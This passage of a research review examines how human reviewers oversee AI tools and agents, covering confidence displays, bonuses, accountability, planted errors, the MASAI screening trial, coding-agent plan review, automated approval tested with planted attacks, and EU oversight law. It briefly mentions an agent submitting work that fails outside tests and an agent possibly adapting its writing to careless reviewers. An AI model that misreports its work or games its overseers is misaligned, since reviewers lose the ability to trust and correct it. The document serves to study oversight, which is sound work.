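Practice is a plausible explanation, since a rater who has learned to find good sources gains less from having someone else find them. But the researchers compared groups of raters rather than following each person over time, and better raters may have been more likely to come back. Later participants could also take part in more than one version of the task. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a display chosen in a short trial with beginners will also suit experts.

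### Stated confidence

A confidence score is meant to direct the reviewer to the cases where the tool is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the tool in the running example makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases and marks 200 cases as doubtful. If 30 of the errors are among those 200, their error rate is 15%, so the reviewer checks them all and catches 24 errors. She accepts the other 800 without checking, because their error rate is only 1.25%. Escaped errors fall from 40 to 16, and the organisation's cost per case falls from $8.00 to $3.60, which is also what it would cost to check everything.

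However, every error the tool makes confidently still gets through. The scheme also depends on the scores being informative. If the tool marked 200 cases at random, their error rate would be 4%, like the rest, and a reviewer who knew this wouldn't check any of them. The small OpenAI model that Xu and colleagues tested had nearly this fault, because it was about as confident when wrong as when right.

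Accurate confidence scores may not be enough either. The fact-checking assistant's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, and Jain and colleagues told raters that they could read it as the chance that the verdict was right. On the difficult sentences it was never above 62%, only a little better than guessing. Yet when the AI was wrong, raters shown the verdict and its confidence score did worse than unaided raters. Raters shown only the verdict didn't do significantly worse than unaided raters, though the difference between the two displays may be due to chance. In the meal experiment, immediate advice that included a confidence score whenever the AI was unsure did no better than immediate advice without one.

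A tool that says it is uncertain and gives no answer may work better than one that gives an answer with a low confidence score. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI that drafts reports for analysts at a security operations centre, who investigate possible cyberattacks. The AI classified each alert as benign, malicious or uncertain. Of the 40 alerts it called uncertain, the analysts closed 26 as benign and left 12 as uncertain, so they usually decided for themselves.

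Across 108 reports, analysts who deleted the AI's recommendation still typically reused 94.2% of its draft, compared with 97.2% for those who kept the recommendation. This is encouraging evidence from real work, because the analysts saved time on writing without handing over the decision. But the counts don't show whether the 26 alerts were harmless, or whether analysts became more or less willing to overrule the AI as they got used to it. The laboratory studies of confidence scores have the same gap, except for the later fact-checking round, where the full display, which included a score, did harm.

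### Both sides, or the reviewer's view first

These measures mostly assume that there is a right answer. For judgement calls, Herdagdelen and colleagues, who ran the farm-advice trial, suggest asking experts for their own view first or having the agent make the best case for each option. *Everything but the Software* (2026) proposes, but doesn't test, having a person record the alternatives and her reasons before accepting an agent's recommendation. Nobody seems to have tested any of these three ideas on professional judgement calls, either in one session or over time.

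In the closest test of arguing both sides, one display in the fact-checking study set a case for "accurate" beside a case for "inaccurate". Raters didn't over-rely on it, but it also didn't help them when the AI's own verdict was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of unaided raters. They may have ignored the display because it contained twice as much text as any other. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides. On a judgement call, a display that has no effect on the decision could count as a success, but only if the analyst has read the arguments.

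The farm-advice trial offers weak evidence that asking for the expert's view first may reduce the agent's influence. In the 38 cases where analysts happened to state a preference before the agent did, their switching rates imply that the agent's effect was about 54 percentage points, compared with 72 overall. The agent still settled about half of the decisions in those cases. The true benefit could be smaller, because people who volunteer an opinion probably hold it more firmly than people who give one because a form requires it.

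The experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team also included a moral dilemma. Participants judged whether it was acceptable to save five people by switching a train to a track where it would kill one, and by pushing a man in front of it. Half saw the track question first and half the pushing question. Those who had used the reflective chatbot gave more similar answers to the two cases, but only when the track question came first. They may have thought harder about what the cases had in common. It is debatable whether this improved their judgement, since many philosophers think that pushing someone is morally different from diverting a train.

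A better test would use the coin toss from the farm-advice trial to choose which option the agent favours. Researchers could also randomly assign analysts to see its recommendation straight away, to record their own view first, or to read a case for each option. If a measure works, the agent's effect should fall well below 72 points. The cases would have to appear in random order, because people may favour whichever they read first. The same analysts would have to take part for several weeks, because someone who has learned that the agent will supply good reasons may start filling in the "your view" box with whatever comes to mind.

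## Changing what reviewers gain or lose by checking

A better display can make checking easier, but a reviewer with little at stake may still not check. Her employer can give her more reason to by paying for careful work, holding her accountable or planting errors for her to find. It can also make real errors easier to report.

### A bonus for working independently

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who sees an AI's answer and either accepts it or solves the problem herself. She gains G if the final answer is right and loses L if it is wrong, and solving the problem takes effort worth c. If the AI is right with probability a and she is right with probability h, she does best to accept its answer whenever

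a ≥ h − c / (G + L).

Suppose a reviewer earns 6 pence for a right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and values the effort of solving a problem herself at 1 penny. If she is right 80% of the time, she will accept the answers of an AI that is right only 64% of the time. She may know that she is better than the AI, but the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort to her.

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, b, for each right answer that she works out herself. The condition for accepting the AI's answer becomes

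a ≥ h + (b·h − c) / (G + L).

A bonus of c/h, here 1.25 pence, makes the last term zero, so she accepts the AI's answer only if the AI is at least as accurate as she is. An employer may not want to offer that much, because if her time is worth a penny to the employer too, accepting a slightly worse answer can be sensible.

To test the idea, the researchers recruited 180 people online and gave them five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. Each image came with an AI's suggestion and a rough indication of how confident the AI was. The AI was better than people on ten of the images, worse on ten and about as good on the rest. The three pay schemes had the same maximum payout, £1.80.

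| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for any right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra pay for solving it oneself | None | 3p on every image | 6p where the AI's confidence was low |
| AI's answer accepted without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people were better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

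Both bonuses sharply reduced acceptance of the AI's answers, as expected, because they paid people not to accept them. Accuracy hardly changed, and the paper's claim that the overall differences in accuracy were highly significant (p < 0.001) is hard to believe. With 60 people in each group, effects this small (about a tenth of a standard deviation) would normally be indistinguishable from chance. The weighted tests seem to have used a sample size much larger than the real one. The gain of seven percentage points on images where people were better than the AI is more promising, but with so few people it could also be due to chance.

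The targeted bonus also slowed people down and increased their mental load. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 16.3 correct answers per person without a bonus, 17.0 with the flat bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. An employer with a backlog might therefore prefer no bonus to the targeted one.

Some people gamed the scheme by choosing to solve an image themselves and then entering the answer the AI had just shown them. With the flat bonus, people who chose to solve an image submitted the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% without a bonus and 32% with the targeted bonus. Some had presumably reached the same answer on their own, but several participants admitted they were after the money. A company that logged these decisions would record the copied answers as independent judgement.

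### When a bonus changes little

In their fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues also tested a bonus of an extra hour's pay for raters who got at least 80% of their ratings right. On the difficult sentences, unaided raters were 68.9% accurate with the bonus and 67.3% accurate without it. Raters who saw search results and quotations were 72.4% accurate with the bonus and 73.3% accurate without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, although raters worked more slowly when they could earn the bonus.

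The bonus seemed to help unaided raters with the sentences that the AI got wrong, raising their accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = 0.049). But even with the bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters who were also offered it (p < 0.001).

This conflicts less with the image experiment than it seems to. Holstein and colleagues rewarded people for not accepting the AI's answer, then measured how often they accepted it. Jain and colleagues rewarded accuracy, however raters achieved it, and counted overreliance only when the AI's help made raters less accurate than they would have been alone. Neither experiment found much benefit in overall accuracy.

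The rewards also worked differently. Each right answer in the image experiment earned a few pence, but a rater in the fact-checking study who was far below 80%, or comfortably above it, gained nothing from one more careful check.

For incentives to help, extra effort also has to be capable of exposing the error. Vasconcelos and colleagues had 114 people solve large mazes with an AI's help, paying them 1 cent for each right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. People followed wrong suggestions less often when they could earn 50 cents. They could find out whether the AI was right by tracing a route through the maze, whereas a fact-checker who searches for longer may just find more web pages that disagree. In terms of the checking threshold, money raises the reviewer's stake but does little good if her catch rate when she checks is low.

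Even in the mazes, highlighting the AI's route had more than two and a half times the effect of the fiftyfold pay rise (2.47 against 0.93 on the statistical model's scale).

### When reporting an error means more work

A reviewer who finds an error often has to explain it or supply the right answer. If this costs her r, catching an error saves her only L − r, and her checking threshold rises to

c / (d·(L − r)).

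In the running example, if each error the reviewer reported made $10 worth of extra work for her, her threshold for checking would rise from a 5% error rate to 6.25%. She would then stop checking a tool that is wrong 6% of the time, and the organisation's cost per case would rise from $4.40 to $12.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this kind of burden on 2,784 people in the United States. Participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong. Half of the participants only had to flag wrong figures, and the other half also had to enter the right ones.

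People who had to enter the right figure flagged fewer figures and missed more errors, but they also flagged fewer correct figures by mistake. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for the participants' characteristics. The extra step may have made some people realise that they couldn't say what was wrong. Requiring it is still a bad choice where a missed error does far more damage than a needless flag.

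Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the figures and another correct the ones the first group flags. This would remove the reason to stay silent, but the second group would have to read the table again. The researchers haven't tested this arrangement.

About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. People with less favourable views of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they wrongly flagged more correct figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographics.

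This experiment is weak evidence for hiring sceptics as reviewers, because more than half of the figures in it were wrong and suspicion was bound to help. With a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, a sceptic's needless flags could easily do more damage than the extra errors she catches would have done. The researchers also did not assign people their attitudes, so sceptics may have differed from the others in ways the study didn't measure.

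The researchers offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate tenth, on top of £1.95 for the task. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small or seemed out of reach, but some errors were also hard to recognise, and a bonus can't do much for people who lack the knowledge to spot them. People caught 82% of figures with the wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules about which emissions to count.

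### Holding reviewers to account

Reviewers might also check more carefully if they expect to have to justify their decisions. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues studied this with a simulated flying task. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how 80 students performed when nobody held them accountable. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges never did.

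Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.9 times on average. Overestimating the aid can't explain this, because students guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for students without it.

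In a later experiment with the same task, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What they were accountable for matters because they had to divide their attention among the joystick, the gauges and the map. A student who had to justify only how well she followed the target would have had good reason to leave the gauges to the aid. Similarly, an office that questions reviewers only about how many cases they clear gives them a reason to approve quickly.

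Accountability did not have the same effect on professionals. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making airline pilots accountable in simulated flights had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever their instructions, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may also be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots already answer for their flights every working day, so an experimenter's instructions may have added little.

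The other evidence is limited. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in work with automation. In both, a researcher was present as an authority figure, and nobody knew how long the effects lasted. In his own experiment, 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner and no authority figure present. Those who expected an interview afterwards behaved differently from the others on three of 11 measures. However, he had told the others he wasn't collecting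 data, so they may simply have taken the game less seriously.

Accountability can also encourage people to do what looks defensible. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that accountability often makes people work harder and decide better, but that guessing what someone else would prefer can lead to worse decisions. A reviewer who thinks her manager trusts the tool may find it safer to be wrong by following the tool than by overruling it. Albright gives a similar explanation for why bail judges follow recommendations. Wilkins cites an earlier review of accountability in general, which found that it usually works best when people know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision, and don't know the views of those they will answer to.

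Accountability is also unfair to a reviewer who has no time to check. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* warns that a person can be formally responsible while relying heavily on the machine. Suppose a proper check takes four minutes and a reviewer has to clear one case a minute. She can check at most a quarter of the cases, so if she catches 80% of the errors in those, she stops at most 20% of all errors. A harsher penalty can't raise that limit and may just encourage her to reject anything that looks unusual.

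### Planting errors

Holding reviewers accountable for accuracy requires knowing whether they were right, and planted errors make this possible. In airport baggage screening, software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, a technique called *threat image projection*. Whether or not the screener spots it, a message then tells her that the threat was fictional, and her employer can use the results to assess and train her.

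Planted images should help screeners, since bursts of frequent targets improved detection of rare ones in the laboratory. It is much harder to show that they help screeners find real bombs, which are too rare for anyone to compare catch rates. A good score on planted images is therefore only indirect evidence of security.

Planted errors can also give a reviewer a reason to check. In the running example, a tool that makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases has an error rate of 2%, well below the reviewer's 5% threshold, so she checks nothing, and the escaped errors cost the organisation $4,000. If the organisation adds 32 cases with planted errors and tells her, 52 of the 1,032 cases are wrong, just over 5%, and she checks them all. The table also shows what happens with a tool that makes half as many errors.

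| | 20 real errors in 1,000 cases | 10 real errors in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cost with no planted errors | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Planted errors needed | 32 | 43 |
| Cost of checks at $2 each | $2,064 | $2,086 |
| Cost of real errors that still escape | $800 | $400 |
| Total cost with planted errors | $2,864 | $2,486 |

Planting errors saves $1,136 with the first tool but wastes $486 with the second. It breaks even at about 13 real errors per 1,000 cases. Unlike the extra errors from a deliberately weaker tool, planted errors do no damage when the reviewer misses them, provided the organisation keeps a list of them and removes them afterwards.

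These figures assume that missing a planted error costs the reviewer $50, the same as missing a real one. If nothing happens to her when she misses a planted error, planting them gives her no reason to check. The figures also assume that planted errors cost nothing to make and that she can't tell them from real ones. If she can, she can catch every planted error and approve everything else without checking it.

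As the tool improves, the payment for right answers needed to keep the reviewer checking grows without limit, but the number of planted errors needed does not. Even with a perfect tool, 53 planted errors per 1,000 cases would be enough to keep her above her threshold. The organisation would then be paying over $2,100 for checks that could find only its own planted errors, which might make sense if it expected the tool to start failing without warning.

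Planted errors can also cause needless overrides by making errors seem more common than they are. Suppose the reviewer who scores proposals for suspicion gives right and wrong proposals scores that average two standard deviations apart, and an escaped error does ten times as much damage as a wrongful override. If 2% of proposals are wrong, her best threshold catches 58% of the errors and rejects 3.6% of the right proposals. If planted errors make her set the threshold for a 5% error rate, it catches 75% and rejects 9.3%. Over 1,000 real cases, she stops about three more errors but makes about 56 more wrongful overrides, so the planted errors do more harm than good even though each escaped error counts ten times as much. They would help her only if her threshold had already been too high.

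Planted errors are a useful but imprecise way to measure reviewers. With 32 of them, an estimated catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. An organisation can't plant errors in judgement calls, where neither option is wrong.

Beck and colleagues suggest planting altered cases throughout a task to see whether people notice them, then adjusting the task accordingly. Their results show that the choice of errors matters. A company that planted only figures with wrong digits would have measured a catch rate of about 82%, even though its reviewers missed more than two thirds of the errors that depended on the rules.

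## Dividing decisions between people and tools, and combining measures

Bonuses, accountability and planted errors are meant to make a reviewer check more of what reaches her. An organisation can also divide the work differently by sending her only the doubtful cases, adding a second reader, asking her to approve plans instead of single steps, leaving routine approvals to software, or having her do some of the work without the tool.

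### Sending people the doubtful cases

Routing saves reviewers' time and concentrates the errors in the cases they check, as an informative confidence score does. Suppose the tool in the running example makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and 15 of them are in the 200 cases routed to the reviewer. She checks those 200, and the organisation's cost falls from $4.00 per case to $2.00.

The other five errors are in cases the tool was confident about, which no person sees. If such errors became more common, perhaps because a supplier changed its forms, nobody would notice. An organisation can guard against this by auditing a random sample of the cases it doesn't send to reviewers. In this example the tool gets about 0.6% of those cases wrong. Suppose auditors examine 100 of them each month, find every error and raise an alarm if there are three or more. If the error rate jumped to 5%, they would raise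 the alarm in about 88% of months, compared with 2–3% before the change.

Reviewers may also prefer routing, where they check only some of the tool's decisions. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases, or on places where the AI was likely to have given points wrongly. But the workshops were about how people experienced the job, and people might prefer to concentrate on borderline cases without catching more errors in them.

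### The MASAI trial

The best field evidence on routing comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial of nearly 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Half of the women had the standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the workflow used for the other half.

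In that workflow, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored below 10, and two read each one that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologists turned them on at the end of their own reading, which made this a partial version of a judge-first procedure. For roughly the riskiest 1%, radiologists were told to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists made the final decision in every case.

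| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The AI workflow cut the number of readings by 44% and found 29% more cancers, with almost no more false alarms. The trial's main outcome was *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to count the AI workflow as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the workflow narrowly met that standard.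 The difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be chance (p = 0.41), although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces "fewer missed cancer cases".

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. This rise overstates the drop in missed cancers, because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found afterwards. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably not otherwise have come to light within two years. Some were presumably dangerous cancers caught early, and others might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, the AI workflow didn't find more of the low-grade, non-invasive cancers that are most likely to be harmless. Finding fewer cancers in the AI group at the next round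 of screening would be good evidence of earlier detection.

The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the software's riskiest group, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them, so they didn't just follow the software. Hernström and colleagues had shown them the scores to make them readier to report cancer where it was likely and more reluctant where it was rare. This uses the prevalence effect deliberately, which makes sense if the scores are good.

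The drawback is that a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who has just been told that cancer is unlikely. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* looked back at how the software used in MASAI scored mammograms from women who turned out to have cancer. The software gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version gave it to 93.5% and 44.5%. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. A second reader couldn't have caught all of them, because some aren't visible at screening.

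MASAI tested the whole workflow at once, so it can't show whether the routing, the visible scores or the delayed marks helped most. Before each session, the radiologists also rolled a die to decide whether to read with AI, so they worked unaided in about half of their sessions. Ordinary clinics probably won't do this. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening. Radiologists who read everything with AI will have much less unaided practice than those in the trial, and MASAI provides no evidence of how well they will read after five years.

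The die could also have affected the comparison if using AI made radiologists worse at reading without it, as the colonoscopy study suggests can happen. The unaided group would then have done worse than it otherwise would, making the AI workflow look better. There is no clear sign of this. Unaided detection was 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 80,000 women, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, and 5.0 over the whole trial.

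### Adding a second reader

A second, independent reading takes more work than a single check, but it can catch more errors. If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and miss errors independently of each other, together they miss 4%.

Two reviewers may also leave the work to each other. Suppose the reviewer in the running example loses $50 only if an error gets past both of them. If she expects her colleague to catch 80% of errors, an error she misses costs her $10 on average, and her checking threshold rises from 5% to 25%. She would then stop checking a tool that is wrong 6% of the time, and the organisation would be paying two people for one person's checks. To prevent this, the organisation can record each reviewer's answer separately and hold each responsible for her own misses, whether or not the other caught them.

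AI can replace one of the two radiologists who read a mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which one radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). AI alone also found about as many (0.98, 0.93 to 1.04). The review warns against averaging such studies with MASAI, because each tested a different way of dividing the work.

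ScreenTrustCAD also tried AI as a third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists couldn't see the AI's result, so it couldn't anchor them. A high enough AI score sent the case to a joint meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This found more cancers than conventional double reading. It saves no reading time, but it gives radiologists a second chance at cases they were wrongly confident about. Routing cases by the AI's confidence doesn't provide that check when the AI is confident and wrong.

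A second look is more useful if it brings new evidence. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on a trial in which AI picked out women who had normal mammograms but a high risk of cancer. Those who then had an MRI had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure". An MRI can show tumours that a mammogram doesn't, so the result doesn't show that another radiologist reading the same mammogram would have helped as much.

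Results from routine screening are also encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI-assisted reading, while the amount of reading fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither was a randomised trial, so other differences may explain part of the gains.

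### Reviewing plans and automating routine approvals

A programmer who approves an agent's plan makes one decision instead of dozens, while changing course still takes little work. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, but the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch more errors by reviewing plans. Direct comparisons of the two kinds of review seem to be lacking.

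Plan review fails if the agent departs from the plan, or if the plan leaves out an important decision, such as how to weight the farms in the farm-advice trial. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest *batch review*, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and then shows all the changes together.

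Someone or something other than the agent also has to test the result. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes 1,750 runs on 50 tasks, in which one model submitted work every time but passed an outside test only 44% of the time. Jarmak adds that a review can record a rejection while the work goes ahead anyway, so an organisation should check that a rejection stops the agent.

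The other way to spare reviewers is to let software approve routine actions, as Claude Code's auto mode does. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the software stopped far more of them than people did. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference may not mean that auto mode is safer, because users chose their own mode and the safety system may have flagged auto-mode sessions for more trivial reasons, which would lower the percentage even if harm was just as common.

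When software approves actions automatically, nobody is there to stop the ones it wrongly lets through. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. The share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't an estimate of what auto mode misses in normal use, because the test attacks were unusually malicious.

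Auto mode goes back to asking the user after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to take over a session that is already going badly and that she has stopped following, which is the problem Bainbridge described in control rooms. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Jarmak suggests giving an agent more freedom one class of action at a time, without treating a good record in one class as evidence about another. That seems sensible, since an agent that edits text files safely may still be dangerous with a database.

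### Working without the tool

Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that wasn't possible. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, or rotate between assisted and unassisted work.

This saves nothing in the short run. It costs time and often some accuracy, in return for keeping up the reviewer's skill.

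The evidence is mostly indirect. Studies of deskilling give some reason to think that practice matters, but they don't show how much a reviewer needs. MASAI's radiologists alternated between working with and without AI and did well, but the trial had no group that always used AI. Researchers could randomly assign reviewers to work without the tool for none, a tenth or a fifth of their time, then compare how many planted errors each group caught after six months.

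Practice can also fail to maintain the skill a reviewer needs. A programmer who writes code by hand every Friday may still get worse at finding faults in an agent's code. She may also choose easy tasks, or skip the practice whenever there is a deadline.

### Legal duties of review

The European Union is making human review a legal duty. Article 14 of its AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the July 2026 wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on the system automatically, known in the article as automation bias.

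These duties don't apply yet. An annotated copy of the law, *Article 14: Human Oversight*, gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education. The date for AI in products covered by Annex I, which other EU safety laws already regulate, is 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, says late technical standards were one reason compliance had been harder than expected.

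Knowing about automation bias does little to prevent it. Skitka's students knew that their automated aid made mistakes, but they often followed it anyway. Article 14 also doesn't specify how much time reviewers must have, what incentives they should have to check, or what share of errors they must catch.

It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Before anyone acts on an identification, at least two competent people must verify it separately, which makes second reading a legal requirement. Separate checks should make it harder for each person to leave the work to the other, but both start from the system's answer and so may make the same mistake. The rule doesn't apply to police, border, migration or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

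The policy scholar Ben Green argues that duties like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. If people can't, a human reviewer makes a faulty tool look safe. The agency can adopt the tool because someone will check it, and when the tool does damage, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Green would instead make agencies show in advance that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they plan. The public would then have to approve the plan.

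One reply is that reviewers are sometimes effective. Allegheny County's call screeners were less likely to follow scores that were wrong, and MASAI's radiologists dismissed most of the software's strongest warnings without any clear rise in missed cancers. Another is that Article 14 describes oversight as a protection against risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied, not as a substitute for a good tool. It also requires oversight to be effective, so a regulator could object to a company whose reviewers stop only one planted error in 20.

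That reply depends on regulators asking for such figures, and Article 14 doesn't tell companies to measure a catch rate. Green seems right that requiring a reviewer achieves little by itself. But his main remedy, evidence that the planned oversight works, could supplement a duty of review rather than replace it. The delayed standards would be an obvious place to ask for that evidence.

### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's proposals

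In their August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should give the needs of the people who oversee AI agents as much weight as the agents' abilities. They sort their proposals into six groups. The paper has no experiments, and the evidence from elsewhere is uneven.

| Group | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording a view before seeing the agent's, questions about assumptions | Mixed results, mostly from short experiments |
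| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do alone, batch review, automatic pre-checks | Automatic checks beat people in Anthropic's test; little on batch review |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times and overrides, planted errors, audits | Useful for measuring reviewers; little proof that it improves them |
| Training and exercises | Work without AI, practice in judging its output | Mixed for training, mostly indirect for work without AI |
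| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shared shifts | Support from research on attention; little from AI review |
| Role design | Expert reviewers, rewards for careful work, reviewers with nothing to gain from approval | Expertise often helps; bonuses have had mixed results |

The paper presents two of its monitoring ideas as new. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when more is at stake. The other is to track whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires, which could mean that the agent is adapting to careless approval. Both seem worth trying, but neither is supported by evidence yet. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may change their behaviour just to satisfy the measure. For example, if an employer flags quick approvals, a reviewer can wait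 before clicking.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that an agent acts, whereas a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The second point is probably stronger. MASAI's radiologists appear to have learned to use their software well, but they used one fixed version and found out whether the women they recalled had cancer. Few people who review agents have either advantage.

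Mitchell and colleagues don't think any single measure is enough. They point out that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time, so these measures still work when her judgement is poor. That is a good reason to include them, but they address different problems. For example, a break may help a tired reviewer but won't help one who has correctly concluded that checking isn't worth her effort.

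### Why measures may work only together

The checking threshold, c / (d·L), shows how two measures that each fail alone can succeed when combined. For the tool that is wrong 2% of the time, a better display might cut the cost of a check from $2 to $1, and a new pay scheme might raise the reviewer's loss per escaped error from $50 to $75. The costs in the table exclude what the organisation spends on the measures.

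| Measures | Checking threshold | Does she check? | Organisation's cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | No | $4.00 |
| Cheaper checks | 2.5% | No | $4.00 |
| Higher stake | 3.3% | No | $4.00 |
| Both | 1.7% | Yes | $1.80 |
| Both, after her catch rate falls from 80% to 60% | 2.2% | No | $4.00 |

An organisation that tried either the display or the pay scheme alone would see no benefit and might abandon it. With both, the reviewer checks everything and the cost falls by more than half. But if she then loses skill and catches only 60% of errors when she checks, she stops checking again. To prevent this, practice without the tool would have to keep her catch rate above about 67%. Keeping it at 80% would be worth up to $2.20 per case.

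The combination also becomes less effective as the tool improves. The easier check is enough on its own when the tool is wrong 4% of the time. At 2% it works only with the higher stake, and at 1% even both are not enough.

This pattern depends on checking being all-or-nothing. If a reviewer can search for a little longer or a little less, as in Lijo's model, each measure should help somewhat by itself. Some conditions may still be necessary whatever other measures are in place. Faas and colleagues describe a theory by Sterz and others in which an overseer is effective only if she has the power to intervene, knows enough, is in control of her own state (not exhausted, for example) and is motivated to do the job. Under this theory, a stop button doesn't help an overseer who can't tell when to press it.

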